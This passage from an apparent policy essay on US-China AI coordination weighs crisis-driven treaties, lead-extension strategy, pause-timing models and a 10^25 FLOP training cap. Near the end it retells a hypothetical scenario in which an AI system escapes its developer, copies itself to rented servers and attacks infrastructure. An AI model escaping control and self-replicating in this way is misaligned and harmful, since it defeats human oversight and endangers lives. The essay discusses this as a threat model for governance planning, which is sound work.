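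Governments' incentives to coordinate may also weaken just as the threshold is reached. A company that has just automated most of its research may be about to pull far ahead, and its government may then see reaching the threshold as a reason to continue. The institute asks governments to plan a response without committing them to carry it out, which makes the plan easier to accept but also easier to abandon later. A binding agreement could reduce this problem by making the response automatic unless both states voted to suspend it, though each would then have to trust the test that triggers it.

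### Acting after a shock

Wilkinson and colleagues start from the present deadlock between the United States and China. The United States can regulate its own companies and sees little reason to do so through a treaty. China won't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models and training processes. A severe crisis could make inaction worse for both countries than an agreement, and leaders could briefly overrule the people who normally block one.

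Three past crises led to different amounts of international coordination. The financial crisis of 2007–08 struck all the major economies, its spread was well understood, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to respond. New capital rules and the Financial Stability Board followed. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganized its response to cyberattacks, but little international governance followed, because no international body had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. COVID-19 killed millions of people but led to few lasting arrangements for handling the next global emergency. Governments disputed its origin, blamed one another and competed for vaccines.

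The three cases suggest which conditions help a crisis lead to good rules, but they are too few and too selectively chosen to show how often that happens. An AI crisis today would meet few of these conditions, and in that respect would be more like the pandemic than the financial crisis. There is no AI equivalent of a central bank or the IAEA, governments would probably disagree about the cause, and an American company's software might do the damage in China.

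Wilkinson and colleagues would improve the odds by preparing modular treaty texts with agreed "red lines", giving AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and developing tools for shutting down models. As an example of a text written in advance, they cite an American-led draft on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The draft existed for years before it had political support, and it helped countries agree on the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol in 2016. But that amendment was added to a treaty with working institutions and decades of practice, which an AI text would lack.

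Leicht expects a less orderly process, with many small agreements on narrow problems that leaders settle in late-night meetings with whatever advice is at hand. One of his models is the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, because it dealt with a single danger from a single state and won support from the United States, China and Russia. The deal didn't last, however. Another model is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The naval arms race continued for four years after the First World War and stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. The treaty supports his point about political timing, but it also worked because rivals could count warships.

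Leicht's essay is undated, but it refers to events of 2025, before the United States and China opened their official dialogue. That dialogue weakens his claim that Washington would take little interest in talks of this kind, but it hasn't produced a limit, so his larger prediction still stands.

He also acknowledges that crisis diplomacy can go badly. At Versailles in 1919, leaders sidelined expert advice and gave way to public anger at Germany, and the treaty they wrote helped destabilize Europe. After an AI disaster, a government might similarly prefer to punish a rival. It might also conclude that it needs stronger AI of its own, and race faster. There might also be no time to negotiate if the disaster is a system that nobody can shut down or a model that has already spread.

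Supporters of this position can reply that they are predicting that leaders will wait for a crisis, not recommending one, and that if leaders won't act sooner, prepared texts are better than none. But a text takes effect as soon as governments sign it, while equipment has to be built first. Suppose the chance of a major AI crisis is 20% in any year. If engineers start now, their chance of finishing before the first crisis is 0.8^3, or 51%, if they need three years and 33% if they need five, compared with zero if they wait for the crisis before starting.

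### What past crises produced quickly

Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001 as evidence that severe threats can bring deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between geopolitical rivals. They add that even then, states might cooperate only if they can verify compliance. Both cases support a narrower version of the claim about severe threats.

In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. Within ten months, they had set up a hotline and signed the partial test ban, which placed real limits on both countries. But they had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958, and scientists had spent years working on how to detect tests. The crisis added urgency to work that was already well advanced, but it didn't settle the dispute over underground tests.

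Seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, the UN Security Council ordered every state to criminalize the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. Governments were cooperating against terrorists, a common enemy, and none of the major powers had to give up a weapon or open a laboratory to a rival. An AI-enabled terrorist attack might bring similar cooperation on misuse, such as tighter controls on who can buy synthetic DNA. It would give less reason to expect the United States and China to limit their own most advanced models. In December 2001, three months after the attacks, the United States announced it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, one of its main arms control agreements with Russia.

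The response to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which Wilkinson and colleagues also cite, followed a similar pattern. Within five months, states adopted conventions on notifying one another of nuclear accidents and providing assistance. A convention on the safety of the power plants took until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports.

In these cases, states moved fastest on warnings, communication and action against outsiders. They quickly accepted limits on themselves only where the other side could already verify compliance. The events of 2026 fit this pattern. Within months of the attack on Hugging Face, Washington and Beijing endorsed a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, but did not endorse any restriction on the systems that cause them. The attack may not have been the reason, since the two governments were already holding trade talks and had other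 motives for a dialogue.

### How a lead changes the bargain

The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about ten times China's AI computing power and is about eight months ahead in capability. It wants to extend that lead before coordination begins. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the computing advantage well above 100-fold and add several months to the capability lead. Stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models could add about seven more, according to an American industry estimate. In the best case, the capability lead would exceed two years.

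A lead gives a country time to be careful. If the United States slowed down alone while China kept its present pace, each month of delay would shorten the American lead by roughly a month. Scher and colleagues think a complete American pause could last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. With a two-year lead, the United States could work on safety for a year and still be a year ahead. Scher and Thiergart accept that strong chip controls and very good protection against theft might make an international agreement unnecessary for a while. Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to catch up within a couple of years, so even a US-China agreement would work only for a limited time without wider enforcement.

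A longer lead could also give Washington more leverage in negotiations, as the institute expects, but it could make Washington less willing to negotiate. In the earlier example, a state scored 10 for winning a race, −20 for losing it and 3 for restraint, so it preferred to race if its chance of winning was above 77%. Suppose the race lasts 12 months, and the lead has a 5% chance of disappearing in any month through theft or a rival's breakthrough. The leader then has a 54% chance of keeping its lead to the end, so restraint is better. If stronger security cuts the monthly risk to 2%, that chance rises to 78%, and racing becomes slightly better.

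That example leaves out the danger from AI itself. If the race also has a 1% chance of ending in a disaster worth −100 to both sides, the value of racing falls from about 3.5 to 2.5, and restraint is better again. A small shared risk can therefore outweigh a secure lead, but only if the leading side believes the risk is real. So evidence about the danger may help an agreement more than a change in the balance of power would.

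China, as the state that is behind, gains from an early cap if it expects the gap to grow, because the cap would let its developers catch up to the limit while holding American developers there. If it expects to close the gap with its own chips, it may prefer to wait and negotiate as an equal. The United States has the opposite incentive in each case. Both will want to sign at the same time only if each doubts that waiting will improve its position, or if each considers the technology a greater threat than the other state.

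Extending the lead could also make China harder to monitor. Scher and Thiergart note that broader export restrictions might speed up China's own chip production. Those chips would come from factories that American inspectors can't currently enter. Beijing may also see an attempt to extend the lead as proof that Washington wants to win, whatever it offers later.

A very large lead could even provoke the crisis that an agreement is meant to prevent. In one of Scher and Thiergart's hypothetical futures, an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, while the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that the United States will use the system to develop superintelligence, and it threatens war. To avoid war, the United States accepts an agreement in which China mostly monitors the United States. The scenario illustrates that even a large lead in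 AI gives a country limited leverage over a rival with nuclear weapons.

### Models of when to slow down

Gan's model addresses how long a pause can last before monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when restraint is worthwhile at all. He considers the interests of people alive today, for whom delay also carries a risk of death because many of them will die of diseases that advanced AI might cure.

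A simplified rule captures the trade-off. It makes sense to keep waiting as long as

yearly fall in the chance of catastrophe × loss from catastrophe > yearly cost of delay

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if developers go ahead now, each year of safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk, and a year's delay is as bad as one extra percentage point of risk. Waiting cuts the risk by 2 points in the first year, 1.6 in the second, 1.3 in the third and just over 1 in the fourth. The fifth year would cut it by only 0.8, so developers should wait four years. If safety work removed only a twentieth of the remaining risk each year, the first year would cut the risk by only half a point, and waiting would not be worthwhile.

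The answer therefore depends on how much researchers can learn during the delay. They may learn more by studying a system close to the dangerous one. Bostrom finds that many of the assumptions he tries favor moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

This supports having limits begin at a threshold, but it makes early preparation more important, because two rivals would have to stop at almost the same moment and check each other immediately. MIRI would object that developers might not recognize the last safe moment. Counting future generations favors waiting longer, because a few years' delay would harm them far less than losing their entire future.

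### One cap at three dates

Suppose the United States and China consider banning any training run above 10^25 FLOP, including post-training. They could agree to the ban now, in two years, or after a serious incident.

| | Now | In two years | After a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would sign? | Probably neither | Depends on the lead and on evidence of danger | Possibly both, if the harm is shared and the cause is clear |
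| What could they check? | Large sites, chip counts and chips that are switched off | Also some of the work at declared sites, if preparation starts now | Whatever they have built by then |
| What would they miss? | Smuggled chips and research by finished models | Smaller clusters and more automated research | Copies already made, and possibly the real cause |

American developers have trained models above 10^25 FLOP for years, so a cap agreed now would constrain them immediately. China would gain from stopping the largest American runs, but it would have to admit inspectors to its factories and deal with perhaps hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips. Both countries would have to open working data centers to intrusive checks, because the equipment for less intrusive ones isn't ready. A register of large sites would be much easier to agree on.

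By late 2028, engineers who started now might have tested network taps and installed them at some of the largest sites. Harack and colleagues expect states to be able to verify such rules after five years of serious effort, so three years of work would remain. The treaty's compute cap would also be out of date. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a cap still at 10^25 FLOP would permit a model as capable as one that needs 9 × 10^25 FLOP with today's methods.

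Waiting two more years would also give negotiators more information, but how useful it is depends on how fast AI research is automated. The Institute for Progress cites leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic who expect full automation of AI research by 2028, and a simple METR forecast in which AI does more than 99% of the tasks by 2032. If the company leaders are right, a training cap in late 2028 could arrive after already trained models had taken over the research. If METR's date is closer, the cap could still matter for a few years. Negotiators would get the same information whether or not they prepared while waiting, but without preparation they would have only today's verification methods, with many more chips to find and smaller clusters to look for.

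The incident could resemble another of Scher and Thiergart's stories, in which an AI system escapes its developer's control, copies itself to rented servers and attacks critical infrastructure, killing hundreds of people. Governments manage to delete every copy. If the attack damaged both the United States and China, and investigators quickly established that nobody had ordered it, both governments might sign a treaty. If it began in an American laboratory and struck only China, Beijing might treat it as an act of war, and a working incident channel would matter more than a draft treaty.

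With a chip register and a tested plan, the two governments could switch off their largest clusters within weeks and confirm that they stayed off while technicians installed equipment for a longer agreement. Without the register and plan, each government would have to trust the other's list of sites during the most dangerous weeks. A training cap might also be the wrong response, because the system in the story had already finished training and the cap would not stop its developer from running it again. The governments would need rules on testing, security and the use of existing models, and would have to write them before public attention moved on.
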